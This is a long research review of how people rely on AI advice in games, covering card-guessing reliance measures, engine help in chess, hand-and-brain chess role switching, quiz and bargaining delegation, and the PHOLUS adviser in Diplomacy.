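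The published comparison can't rule this out, because it includes every wrong first guess, whether or not the AI favored the right answer. Relative AI reliance would count only the cases in which the AI was right. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also calculated the best accuracy a sensible player could reach with both confidence numbers. As their theory predicts, it was lower with poor alignment, but only barely, so the limit the theory describes explains little of the gap between the groups.

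The corrected AI is a cleaner test because its players and the reference group saw cards biased in the same way. The researchers sorted earlier rounds into four bands by the player's confidence and split each band into five by the AI's confidence. They replaced the AI's number with the true share of red cards in earlier rounds of the same type. In the example, an ideal correction would change 54% to 62% for the player who saw few red cards, and to 46% for the one who saw many.

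The improvement was only 2 points. The evidence for it was strong when players' first guesses were right but weak when they were wrong, where the data made an improvement only about 2.6 times as probable as no improvement. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez think finer bands or more data would help. The method also needs the player's confidence before the system displays its own, so it couldn't work for players who see the advice immediately.

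### Effects that may depend on inexperience

The link between claimed familiarity and poor play is the result most likely to depend on having no real experts among the players. Hardly anyone can have practised the Diner's Dilemma, so people who claim to know it well are often mistaken. But a chess player who claims to be strong usually has a rating to support the claim, and may be right to overrule a weak adviser. Trained players sometimes ignore good advice, but an experimenter can't assume their confidence is misplaced without checking their strength.

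The benefit of explanations for people who admitted to knowing little may also depend on their inexperience. A bar chart of expected points gives a beginner a reason to prefer one dish, but an experienced player could do a similar calculation unaided. The participants who ignored the chart in the dining game claimed experience they didn't have, so the experiment can't show how real experts would respond.

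As for the preference for machines, Sharan and Romano cite a 2019 study by Logg and colleagues in which ordinary people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The effect weakened when experts chose between the algorithm and their own judgement. Nobody can be an expert at the higher-or-lower game, so even a stronger result there would be weak evidence about chess players.

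Misalignment probably depends least on inexperience. It arises whenever players feel surest where they are most often wrong and the adviser's confidence doesn't reveal this, which could happen to a chess master in an unfamiliar kind of position. Practice might still reduce the damage. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez suggest that people who played longer could learn when to trust their own confidence and when to rely on the AI's. Their players had only 24 rounds, and the feedback was noisy, since even the best guess on a pile that is 62% red loses 38% of the time.

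## Engine help at critical moments in full chess games

A bad guess in the card games had no effect on the next card, but a player who accepts a recommendation in a full chess game has to play on from the resulting position. That position may be too hard for them even if the move was right.

An engine that helped on every move would be playing the game itself, so researchers let it help only a few times. They have to decide when it should help, and whether it should name a move or only warn the player that the decision matters.

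### What a few engine moves are worth

Keren (2026), in *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess*, calculated how much a few engine moves add to a player's expected score. Two weakened engines of equal strength played each other, and a full-strength engine chose a few of White's moves. A win counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. White averaged 0.51 without help, because moving first is a slight advantage.

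| Engine moves allowed | Average score, well timed | Average score, randomly timed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.553 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.570 |

By the standard Elo formula, going from 0.51 to 0.67 is like gaining about 115 rating points, and going from 0.51 to 0.91 is like gaining nearly 400, so each well-timed move is worth roughly 100 points. Timing accounts for most of the gain. Five randomly timed moves produced an average of only 0.585, well below the result of a single well-timed one. In most positions, the weaker engine would probably have played a reasonable move anyway, or its mistake would not have changed the result.

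These scores are a baseline for comparison with human players and don't predict how much people would gain. The weakened engine always played the move it was given, and the help didn't affect its later play, whereas a person might get lazy or lose their train of thought. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also found that an engine's mistakes poorly imitate those of a weaker human. If people gained less from the same number of well-timed moves, part of the difference might come from how they respond to being helped.

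### Naming the move or only giving a warning

Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested two kinds of help on people for their 2025 working paper, *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration*. An action signal names the move to play. An attention signal warns that a decision is critical without naming a move.

About 300 chess players from 55 countries took part, ranging from amateurs to elite professionals, and 36 held official master titles. They played full games, some with action signals, some with attention signals and some without help. Action signals revealed the best move at certain critical moments, while attention signals flagged the same kind of moment but left the player to find the move. The advice was highly accurate.

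Poulidis and colleagues looked separately at the flagged move, the moves that followed and the result of the game. Action signals improved the flagged move more, and players made that move quickly. But in the moves that followed, players made more mistakes and took longer to decide, which the researchers call the "uncharted waters" effect. Attention signals made players slow down at the critical moment. This improved the flagged move by less, but players also played better afterwards.

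Both kinds of signal were better than no help, so the later mistakes after an action signal reduced its benefit but didn't cancel it. This is plausible given how much a single well-timed move is worth in Keren's calculation. The researchers' summary in INSEAD Knowledge, *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit was lost to later mistakes.

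Ciancarini and Pareschi call such an improvement "augmentation" and use "synergy" for cases where the player and engine together also do better than the engine alone. Synergy was not possible here because a full-strength engine would have done better than any of the participants.

The researchers also warn in their summary that relying on action signals can become over-reliance that displaces human judgement. Over-reliance in this sense differs from accepting wrong advice, which players in this experiment had little chance to do. The harm came from accepting correct advice. Measures such as relative AI reliance would not detect this harm because they score only the decision on which the advice appeared, not later ones.

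### Why a warning is enough for an expert

Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of action signals from attention signals alone. Less experienced players got less from a bare warning.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose an expert finds the best move in 50% of critical positions without help, 86% after a warning, and 100% with action signals, which the expert always follows. The warning adds 36 percentage points, which is 72% of the 50-point benefit of naming the move. A beginner might go from 20% without help to 30% with a warning and 100% with the move. The warning then provides an eighth of the benefit, because knowing that a good move exists doesn't help someone who can't find it.

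The expert's percentage is high in this example both because the expert makes better use of the warning and because the expert has less to gain from being told the answer. A figure of 70% would be less impressive if experts had hardly needed the action signals.

Attention signals encourage effort, but they also give players information about the position. In an ordinary game, a player doesn't know whether the current position contains something worth finding. A warning removes that uncertainty, so the player keeps looking, as they would in a puzzle they know has a solution. Without a warning, the player might reasonably conclude that the move matters less and save time. Both inferences depend on the warnings being accurate. If a system raised many false alarms, players would use up their clock time on positions where any sensible move would do.

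Poulidis and colleagues suggest action signals for decisions where speed matters more than reflection, such as avoiding a mid-air collision, and attention signals where people have time to think. This is sensible, but their evidence comes from chess, where a player who ignores a warning loses at most a game, and from advice that was almost always right. If the adviser were unreliable, a wrong action signal could lead the player to a bad move, while a wrong attention signal would mostly waste time.

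### Less effort or harder positions

Poulidis and colleagues think players followed a good move with worse ones because the action signal interrupted their thinking and reduced their effort. One participant admitted, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

Laziness alone doesn't explain the timing, because players who had stopped trying should have made the later moves faster, and these players made them more slowly. A more convincing version of the explanation is that they had put off the analysis. Someone who finds a strong move unaided has usually considered the opponent's likely replies and how to meet them, while someone who copies the move has to start that analysis after the opponent has replied.

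The slower moves might be partly harmless, since a player who spends two seconds on a copied move has more time to think about later ones. That would not explain the extra mistakes.

The other explanation is that the engine's move took players into positions they would not have chosen. Players tend to pick moves whose consequences they understand, while an engine picks the move with the best evaluation, which may mean giving up a piece for an attack that works only if every following move is exact. A player in such a position could try as hard as ever and still make mistakes.

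Both explanations predict the better play after attention signals, so this result doesn't favor either one. A player who receives only a warning has to do the analysis and also ends up in a position of their own choosing.

An experiment could test whether players' mistakes after engine help come from reduced effort or from difficult positions. The engine would recommend either its best move or one that leads to an easier position, and players would see the recommendation either immediately or after studying the board for 30 seconds. If reduced effort causes the later mistakes, the delay should prevent many of them, whichever move the engine recommends. If difficult positions cause them, the easier move should help even when players see it immediately.

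### Lines that only a strong player can follow

A 2025 paper, *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, estimates how difficult an engine's expected sequence of moves is for players of different strength. The calculation starts from the gap, in centipawns, between the best move and the second best. The probability that a player picks the best one is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/Δ₀))

where Δ₀ represents how large a difference the player can detect. The paper uses values of 100 for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 10 for experts.

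Suppose the best move is 50 centipawns better than the alternative at each of the next eight half-moves, four by each side. A player has to foresee the opponent's moves as well as choose their own. A beginner has a 62% chance of picking the right move each time, an intermediate player 73% and an expert over 99%. The chance of getting all eight right is about 2% for the beginner, 8% for the intermediate player and 95% for the expert.

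The paper takes −log₂ of that chance to get entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. In the example, the beginner's entropy is 5.5 bits, the intermediate player's 3.6 and the expert's 0.1. The maximum for eight half-moves is 8 bits, when each choice is between two equally likely moves. The paper treats 4 bits, equivalent to 16 equally likely sequences, as about the limit of what people can manage.

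The positions came from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. Average entropy stayed between 6 and 7 throughout the game with the beginner's setting, but started around 4 and fell in the middle of the game with the expert's. About 64% of positions were within one pawn of equality, and in these positions the engine's sequence of moves was often difficult even for experts.

No beginner played these positions, so the results depend on whether the formula describes how beginners choose. It probably fails in one important respect, because it makes a move easier to find the more the move matters, while almost all amateurs may miss a surprising sacrifice even when it is the only winning move. Two moves of equal value also add a full bit of entropy, even though the player loses nothing by picking either. High entropy therefore shows that the best move is hard to identify, but not that a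 serious mistake is likely.

### The value of a move in this player's hands

In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) measured difficulty by estimating how well a player of a given strength usually does from a position, rather than whether the player will find each best move. A value-aware intervention is a recommendation chosen using this estimate.

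The gain from a suggested move is its expected result if this human plays on, minus the expected result without help:

gain(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the position and a is the suggested move. Q(s, a) is the player's expected score after playing a and continuing alone, and V(s) is the expected score if the player also chooses the current move alone.

In an invented position, the player's expected score without help is 0.50. The engine's best move gives an expected score of 0.80 if perfect play follows, but only 0.55 if this player chooses the remaining moves. A simpler move gives 0.70 with perfect play and 0.65 with this player's own moves.

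| Suggested move | Expected score with perfect play | Expected score for this player | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine's best move | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Simpler move | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The simpler move is weaker than the engine's move, but it is three times as useful to this player. Suppose the engine's move requires one exact follow-up. If the player finds it, the expected score is 0.80; otherwise it is 0.30. A player who finds the follow-up half the time averages 0.55, compared with 0.65 for the simpler move. The player would have to find it 70% of the time for the two moves to be equally good. A stronger player might well do so, and should then receive the engine's move.

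A perfect player would gain nothing from a recommendation, because they would already choose the move with the highest expected score. Human players often don't choose the move that would give them the best results, even given their own skill level. In those positions, the gain is positive and a recommendation could help.

The same formula can be used to decide when to help. If the assistant can step in only once, it should wait for the position with the largest gain. During a real game it can't know which positions will come up, so it has to compare the gain available now with the gain it can expect from waiting. It should take a gain of 0.15 if the best later gain is likely to be 0.10, but wait if the best later gain is likely to be 0.20.

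The calculation is harder with several interventions, because Q(s, a) assumes that the human plays the rest of the game alone. A difficult position is less dangerous if the engine will help again two moves later. Narayanan and colleagues kept the simpler formula as an approximation and had the assistant intervene whenever the gain passed a fixed threshold.

### What the simulations found

To estimate these values, the researchers trained a neural network on 256 million positions from Lichess games by players rated from 400 to 2800. Like Maia, the network predicts the moves people make. It also takes the player's rating as an input and estimates the result of the game if both sides continue at that level.

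They first tested single interventions on 100,000 random positions at each of five ratings, from 800 to 2400. For each position, they compared the move the human had played, Stockfish's choice and the value-aware choice. The network played out the game 64 times after each move.

The value-aware move gave the best average result at every rating. Its advantage over Stockfish's move was more than 2 percentage points for players rated 800 but only about 0.3 points for those rated 2400. Strong players can handle most of the positions that Stockfish's moves lead to, so they benefit less from easier ones. The differences are small partly because the positions were random, and Keren's randomly timed moves added little for the same reason.

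This test favours the value-aware method because the network that chose the move also played the rest of the game. The method was therefore tested on the kind of player it was designed for. A real player who differs from the network would benefit less.

The researchers then simulated 2,560 full games for each combination of method, threshold and rating. For players rated 800, value-aware help worked better than Stockfish's even when the assistant chose half of the moves. For players rated 2400, it worked better only when the assistant chose up to about 5% of moves, or two in a 40-move game. With more frequent help, Stockfish's moves were better, because it doesn't matter whether the human can find a difficult follow-up if the assistant will supply it.

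When the assistant chose about 5% of moves, the positions where it stepped in for players rated 800 were unusually likely to involve a vulnerable enemy king. Such players may reach a winning attack without knowing how to finish it. The pattern was weaker at higher ratings, and at 2400 king safety was not among the ten features that best distinguished the chosen positions. These features only describe the positions, since the assistant did not use them to decide when to step in.

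### Twenty players and 600 games

In the human experiment, 20 players from local chess clubs each played 30 games, ten with the human move, ten with Stockfish's and ten with the value-aware one. Every game began from a position in which that move had already been played. The participant then took over against the network, which was set to the rating for which the position had been selected. Players had three minutes each per game, plus two seconds for every move they made.

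Detecting the small differences found in random positions could have taken tens of thousands of games. The researchers therefore chose positions where they expected the value-aware move to raise the player's score by at least 20 percentage points compared with both Stockfish's move and the network's predicted human play.

| Rating | Players | Games per method | Value-aware moves compared with Stockfish's |
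|---|---|---|---|
| 800–1600 | 7 | 70 | Better, by more than 35 percentage points |
| 1600–2000 | 6 | 60 | Better |
| 2000–2400 | 7 | 70 | No detectable difference |

Below 2000, the value-aware moves also led to significantly better results than the human moves (p < 0.001 for both comparisons).

Choosing positions where a model predicts the largest benefit also tends to select those where it overestimates the benefit, so the real benefit is usually smaller than predicted. Surprisingly, it was larger for the lowest group of players, which suggests that Stockfish's moves left them in even more trouble than the network predicted.

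Among the strongest players, the predicted 20-point advantage didn't appear. The network may have underestimated how well strong players handle difficult positions, and Narayanan and colleagues note that strong play is harder to model. But with 70 games per method, the margin of error is roughly 17 points either way, before allowing for differences between the seven players, so the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage.

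The fast time limit may have exaggerated the effect, since a player with three minutes for a game has little chance to work out an exact follow-up that they might find with half an hour. The selected positions were also deliberately unrepresentative, so the experiment shows that being given an engine's best move can hurt a club player, but not how often that happens in ordinary games.

The difficulty of the positions helps to explain the later mistakes in the experiment by Poulidis and colleagues. In all three conditions, participants took over a position they had not created, and they had not just copied a move instead of thinking. Reduced effort therefore can't explain why they did so much worse after Stockfish's moves. This suggests that hard positions are enough to seriously harm the play of people rated below 2000, at least when the positions are selected for that purpose.

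Reduced effort is a more plausible explanation among stronger players. The group rated 2000 to 2400 handled Stockfish's positions about as well as the easier ones. If titled players also make more mistakes after action signals, lack of preparation is a more likely cause than positions too hard for them. Comparing the drop in performance across ratings would test this. The drop should shrink as players get stronger if difficult positions cause it, but need not shrink if reduced effort does.

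### Advice that nobody could refuse

Participants in the experiment by Narayanan and colleagues could not reject the recommended move because it was already on the board. The researchers assumed that players would follow every recommendation, so their results measure the value of the advice, not whether people accept it.

How often players accept advice could change which advice is better in practice. In the invented position, the engine's best move gains 0.05 and the simpler move gains 0.15, three times as much. If the player accepts the engine's move 40% of the time and the simpler one 70% of the time, and otherwise does as well as they would without help, the average gains are 0.02 and 0.105. The simpler move then gains about five times as much.

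The simpler move could also help less on average, because it is objectively weaker and a player who knows that Stockfish ranks another move higher might refuse it. If players accepted the engine's move 90% of the time and the simpler one 20% of the time, the average gains would be 0.045 and 0.03. An assistant might then have to explain that it chose the simpler move because the player could handle what came next, which some players would find helpful and others insulting.

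If the player already intended to make the simpler move, recommending it adds nothing, even if it appears to gain a lot over that player's average result. A propose-then-revise version of the experiment could record the player's intended move, offer one of the two recommendations, and let the player decide and continue the game. This would show how often players accept each kind of advice and how their games turn out when they do.

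## Hand-and-brain chess: when players hand over control

In hand-and-brain chess, two partners share each side. The "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" chooses which knight to move and where. The brain can't hint at the move it has in mind. Partners usually keep the same roles for the whole game, but an experimenter can pair a person with an engine and let the person choose a role on every turn. The person must then hand over part of each decision, and the experimenter sees which part they keep.

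### How much each role decides

White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game. If the brain says "pawn", the hand can move any of eight pawns one or two squares, so 16 moves remain. If the brain says "knight", four remain. The hand therefore makes most of the decision. When a player is in check and only two pieces can move, the brain can decide more than the hand, because naming the piece may leave only one legal move.

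The number of moves the hand can choose from doesn't measure how much the choice matters. The Chess.com guide *Hand And Brain* gives an endgame in which the brain will probably say "queen". The hand can then move the queen to a7 or b7, which is checkmate, or to c7, which is stalemate and therefore a draw.

Suppose a player sees a queen move that gives checkmate, but expects the engine, if told "queen", to give mate 90% of the time and stalemate 10% of the time. With a draw worth half a point, the player can expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 points as the brain. As the hand, the player can give mate immediately if the engine names the queen, or make a safe king move and mate later if it names the king. The hand is therefore the better role, even though the brain decides first.

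### Committing before the partner moves

Players can compare a recommended move with their own before accepting it, but they must choose a role before seeing what their partner will do. The choice of role therefore reflects what they expect from the partner rather than their judgement of one suggestion. If the player in the endgame expected a stalemate only 1% of the time, playing as the brain would be worth 0.995, and the choice of role would hardly matter.

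The measures from propose-then-revise experiments also don't apply here. When the player picks a role, there aren't two moves that could differ, and there is no wrong advice to accept. A role switch is therefore unrelated to the switch rate. Neither role amounts to full reliance, because in both the player does one half of the job and delegates the other.

A role could still be judged by the results it is likely to produce. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, built a program that makes this calculation for the brain. For each piece type p, it computes

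value(p) = Σ P(m | p) × w(m)

where m runs over the legal moves with that type of piece, P(m | p) is the chance that the hand picks m, and w(m) is the chance of winning afterwards. The program names the piece with the highest value. A brilliant knight move is worth little to it if the hand will probably make a different knight move.

Hamade and colleagues used only engines in their experiments. Both teams had the same hand, a version of Maia that imitates players rated 1100, and the opposing team's brain was Leela. The most successful brain against Leela's team was a program that searched ahead using Maia's predictions. It scored 60% against that team, but only 0.5% against Leela in ordinary chess.

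So the weaker chess player was the better partner. It won even though the moves Maia played under its direction were slightly worse on average than those Maia would have chosen alone. When the weaker brain steered Maia to the move it wanted, the opponents replied with bigger mistakes than they made after similar interventions by Leela. A person judging such a partner move by move might well undervalue it.

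### An engine partner of unknown strength

Yang's *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess* describes a 2025 experiment with eight local chess club members, whose Chess.com blitz ratings ranged from 400 to 2200. The researchers paired them with Maia, set to a rating of 1500, because they wanted a partner whose mistakes would make sense to people. Yang expected that players paired with Stockfish would make the engine the brain almost every time.

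The researchers didn't tell players Maia's rating. Each player first tried four practice positions for five turns each, then played a full game as White against a computer opponent close to their strength. The researchers recorded eye movements, faces, thinking time, roles and moves, and interviewed the players afterwards.

Maia was probably much stronger than the weakest player and much weaker than the strongest. The exact gaps are unknown because Maia's rating comes from Lichess and the players' ratings from Chess.com.

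The researchers have since expanded the experiment to 21 players, who each played one full game with an AI partner. The teams won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4. The players were the hand on 609 moves and the brain on 558. The results below come from this larger group unless credited to Yang.

### When players switched

Players changed roles on 405 of 1,167 moves, or about 35%, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen by coin toss. They may have tended to stay in the role they had just played, or they may have preferred one role overall. A player who chose the hand on a random 80% of turns would switch only 32% of the time.

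For the main analysis, the researchers removed the first move of each game and positions already won or lost. This left 992 choices, including 341 switches.

| Measure | Switched role | Kept role | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze entropy before choosing | 5.04 | 4.78 | < 0.001 |
| Vertical spread of gaze | 633 pixels | 563 pixels | < 0.001 |
| Gaze dwell time divided by thinking time | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
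| Average centipawn loss | 78.9 | 59.9 | 0.005 |

Gaze entropy measures how unpredictably a person's eyes move. Players looked around the board more before switching, which fits the idea that they were reconsidering how to divide the work. The differences were small, about a fifth of the usual variation between turns.

A program estimated from video how surprised players looked after the opponent's move, as a measure of their emotional state. Estimated surprise was about the same before switches as at other times (p = 0.88). This could mean that surprise doesn't prompt people to switch, or that chess players don't show much surprise on their faces.

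The evidence on whether players switch more in difficult positions is mixed. Yang reports that players were more likely to switch in complex positions. In the larger group, the researchers measured difficulty with a fragility score, which is higher when a position is closer to being decisive. Fragility before the choice was about 19% higher on switch turns, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.126). Judging from the published standard error, the true difference could be anywhere from a 5% decrease to a 49% increase. Fragility after the move was 31% higher on switch turns (p = 0.021), so sharper positions tended to follow switches.

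### What players said about trust and control

Before the game, 13 of the 21 players said they would rather be the brain if their partner was weaker or about as strong. Fourteen preferred to be the hand if their partner was more than 100 points stronger. Their choices during the game therefore depended partly on how good they thought the AI was.

In the interviews, many players said that naming the piece gave them more control. They chose to be the brain to protect a valuable piece or limit the damage the AI could do. When they faced too many options, particularly in the opening, they chose to be the hand and let the AI narrow them down. Under time pressure, one player became the hand to avoid working out what the AI would do with a named piece, while another became the brain because the AI would move quickly.

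A few bad moves could change a player's approach for the rest of the game. One player began restricting the AI's options after it lost a knight early, and another became convinced the AI was playing badly on purpose. Others gave it the benefit of the doubt, thinking it might have calculated further ahead than they had.

Some players chose a role to test the AI. One became the hand when a piece was under attack, to see whether the AI would name that piece. This choice should not be counted as reliance, because the player was still deciding whether to rely on the AI. The test also took little effort, since a player who already knows the right answer learns something about the AI whichever piece it names.

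Players' average trust in the AI after the game was 3 on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers call this a lack of trust, but they call the same average for alignment with the AI's moves neutral, which seems more accurate. Winners rated their trust 0.92 points higher than the other players did (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 2.10), but the experiment had only 21 participants, too few to establish whether winners trusted the AI more. Even a clear difference would not show that trust had helped them win, because players gave their ratings after they knew the result.

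### Weaker moves on switch turns

Centipawn loss is the amount by which a move lowers the engine's evaluation of the player's position. After adjusting for differences between players, the researchers found that this loss was about 29% higher on turns when players switched roles. The standard error implies a range from about 8% to 54%. The raw averages differed by 19 centipawns.

Players switching to the brain and leaving the move to a weaker partner can't account for much of the gap. Switches within a game must alternate between the two roles, so about half lead to each. When players kept their role, they were also the hand on about half of the turns, so the AI chose the move about equally often whether or not they switched.

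Another explanation is that choosing a role takes effort, which leaves a player less attention for the position. One player described being the brain as "double thinking", because it meant finding a good piece to move and predicting what the AI would do with it.

Difficult positions could also cause both the switch and the weaker move. The fragility result doesn't rule this out, because a position can be hard for a particular player without being fragile. To separate the explanations, an experimenter could let players request a switch and randomly refuse some requests. If moves were just as weak when players were refused, the switch would not be the cause.

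The sample is better suited to comparing turns than people. Each player made dozens of choices, so the researchers could compare a player's switch turns with the same player's other turns. They accounted for some players making better moves than others, but assumed that switching had the same effect on everyone, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the published error. Each person also played only one game, so the study can't show whether players learn to choose better roles as they get to know a partner.

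### Predicting a switch

The researchers trained a program to predict, second by second, whether a player was about to change roles. It used gaze, time, the position and the player's earlier choices. They tested it only on players whose data had not been used to train it, and left out one person whose gaze data were missing.

They scored it by PR-AUC, which summarises what share of the predicted switches are real as the program catches more of the actual switches. A perfect program scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.39 because 39% of the moments came from turns that ended in a switch. The full program scored 0.56. The table also gives ROC-AUC, the chance that the program rates a random switch moment as more likely to end in a switch than a random stay moment.

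| Information used | PR-AUC | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Position only, as encoded by a later Maia | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Gaze, time and chess context | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Gaze and time | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Random guessing | 0.39 | 0.50 |

These scores suggest that gaze did not contribute strongly to the predictions, although the researchers say it did. The program did little better than chance with only gaze and time, but it achieved most of its full score with only the encoded position. Adding all the other inputs to the position raised PR-AUC by 0.05, about as much as the score varied between groups of test players.

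Out of 100 moments, about 39 would lead to a switch. The full program would flag about 43 moments, and 22 of those would lead to a switch. That is better than chance, but if a system offered to change roles at each flagged moment, about half of its interruptions would be unnecessary.

### Delegation in a quiz and a bargaining game

The quiz tournament in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) measured delegation and advice-taking in the same people. On some questions, an AI teammate could answer by itself unless the team had muted it for the rest of the game. On others, the team saw the AI's suggestions in a propose-then-revise design. A muted AI still made suggestions on the second kind of question, so a team could stop it from answering alone and still use its advice.

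Muting was generally a good decision. Eight of the nine teams scored more on the first kind of question than the researchers estimated they would have with their AI teammates always active. Teams muted later than the ideal moment in 73% of cases, but the researchers chose that moment with perfect knowledge of the questions and the AI's answers, while the teams had to see some mistakes first. One team muted an AI immediately after it answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ.

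People may also keep control when delegating would serve them better. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each person played one game with an Advisor that recommended offers, one with a Coach that commented on the player's own offers, and one with a Delegate that acted for them. All three assistants used the same language model, which played the game better than people did. Players could ignore the help on any turn.

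More participants preferred the Advisor (44%) than the Delegate (19%), but only access to the Delegate significantly increased the groups' total gains. With the Advisor and the Coach, players often changed or ignored the model's suggestions, which were better on average than the players' own offers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the Delegate did better because players did not filter its offers.

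The same filter could be useful in hand-and-brain chess, where a strong player might have good reason to restrict a partner like Maia, but a beginner would have much less. Testing whether players make this distinction would require many more than 21 people, with enough at each level to compare players weaker than the engine with stronger ones.

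## Diplomacy: advice on moves and messages

In an experiment with the board game Diplomacy, beginners and veterans received advice from the same strong program, which helps show whether experience affects how much advice people accept. The advice covered both moves and messages to other players.

Diplomacy has seven players, each commanding the armies and fleets of a European power just before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, which work as points, and a player wins by holding 18. Each turn, players negotiate in private, one-to-one conversations, then secretly write orders for all their units. All orders take effect at the same time. All units are equally strong, so capturing a defended territory takes support from a second unit, which may belong to another player.

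Meta AI explains in its account of Diplomacy that no agreement is binding, so a player can promise support and then attack. Even players who keep their own promises can be attacked. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which presents software for testing language models at the game, describes a match in which the model Kimi-K2, playing France, invaded Italy even though Italy had kept its earlier agreements with France.

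### Why the advice is hard to judge

A chess engine can score a move by looking for the opponent's best reply. In Diplomacy, the other six players choose their orders at the same time, so the value of a move depends on what they happen to do. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, write this value as

u_i(a_i, a_−i, s)

where a_i is player i's orders, a_−i is everyone else's, s is the position and u_i is the future reward player i can expect. In one of their examples, France believes Italy's false promise to move an army into Munich, and loses Burgundy and then Marseilles to Germany. If France had seen through the promise, it could have defended Burgundy.

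In an invented example, Italy asks France to attack Germany and promises to join in. The table shows how many supply centres France can expect later.

| France's orders | Italy keeps its promise | Italy breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 6 | 2 |
| Defend | 4 | 4 |

Attacking is better if Italy is more than 50% likely to keep its promise. If the chance is 60%, attacking is worth 4.4 centres on average and defending is worth 4, so an adviser should recommend the attack. Yet in 40% of such cases Italy will break its promise, and the recommendation will look like a mistake. A researcher who judged advice by its outcome would count the players who followed it in those cases as over-reliant.

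France may also know more than the adviser about whether Italy is trustworthy, for instance from earlier games. Rejecting the advice could then be right even if the adviser made the best use of the information it had.

### Turning a Diplomacy program into an adviser

CICERO, which Meta introduced in 2022, combines a language model with a program that plans moves. In 40 online games against people, it scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) later ran 24 games in which people knew that some of their opponents were programs, and CICERO won 20 of them.

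*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) turned CICERO into an adviser called PHOLUS. Players enter their planned moves at the start of each turn, before they negotiate. PHOLUS uses these moves, the player's past messages and the board position to work out what CICERO would do in the player's place. It displays CICERO's orders as move advice. For message advice, it suggests whom to write to and what to write. PHOLUS recalculates its advice whenever the player sends a message.

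In the researchers' example, a person playing Austria plans an ambitious opening that depends on Italy and Russia cooperating. PHOLUS suggests a more defensive one. The player combines the two, allying with Italy against Turkey but using the army in Vienna to guard against a Russian attack. A simple count of accepted suggestions can't record that the player partly followed the advice.

PHOLUS uses players' moves and messages to infer what they want, and players can't give it a general aim, such as staying friends with Germany until Austria is beaten. It sometimes recommended attacking a power the player hoped to ally with.

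### Twelve games and 41 players

Gu and colleagues recruited experienced players from two Diplomacy websites, webDiplomacy and Backstabbr, and from people who attended in-person tournaments. They recruited novices, who had never played Diplomacy and didn't know its rules, through university board-game clubs. Everyone received a $70 gift card for each game and could earn up to $29 more by playing well.

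The experiment had 12 games with 41 players, two to five in each game, and CICERO played the remaining powers. Games lasted about three hours, with ten minutes for each turn. On every turn, the software randomly assigned each player to receive no advice, message advice, move advice or both, so the same person played under different conditions within one game. The data cover 1,070 player turns.

| Players | Move advice accepted | Message advice accepted |
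|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Veterans | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

Experience affected players' acceptance of move advice much more than their acceptance of message advice. Novices accepted move advice about five times as often as veterans did, but they accepted message advice less than twice as often.

Gu and colleagues don't define acceptance precisely, and their totals are hard to reconcile. The table has 872 pieces of move advice for novices, but their analysis of novices' moves has 333, possibly because PHOLUS produced new advice after every message. If the table includes every version, a player who ignored two versions and followed the third would have an acceptance rate of 33% for that turn.

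### Why players wrote their own messages

Players could use the idea of a suggested message without accepting its wording. When PHOLUS suggested "bounce in Galicia again?", meaning that two armies should block each other there, one player wrote "Do you want to bounce in Galicia again?" Gu and colleagues measured such similarities with SMATCH, which compares diagrams of two sentences' meanings and scores their overlap from 0 to 1. This pair scored 0.74. Many pairs scored high, so they concluded that players often sent slightly altered versions of the advice.

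SMATCH doesn't separate rewording from rejection very well, at least in the middle of its range. One player replaced the suggestion "I can't, gotta keep France out of Bur" with a politer refusal that gave the same reason, and the pair scored 0.56. Another player ignored the suggestion "Russia is going to attack you!" and wrote an unrelated message, "I'm going to hold Mars", which scored 0.55. Even a close match doesn't prove that the player took the idea from PHOLUS, because both were responding to the same conversation.

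Players also had good reasons to reject message advice. In one game, Italy had captured Warsaw and expected Russia to retake it. PHOLUS suggested that Italy answer Russia's complaint with excuses, including "I thought you were lying". Italy instead asked Turkey for support, got it and kept Warsaw.

CICERO is worse at negotiating than at tactics. In the 24 earlier games, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues counted a persuasion attempt as successful if the other player's final orders included a suggested move that was not in their original plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and CICERO in 10.9%. The Decoder reported at launch that CICERO's messages sometimes contradicted its plans or gave illogical reasons. Low acceptance of its messages is therefore weak evidence of under-reliance.

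### What following blindly would look like

Gu and colleagues say that even novices did not follow the move advice blindly. An acceptance rate can't establish this, because it doesn't show whether players checked the advice before accepting it. As in Connect Four, a player could check every recommendation and accept nearly all of them, or accept every third one without reading it. The novices' average of 32.6% could also come from about a third of them copying every recommendation and the rest copying none.

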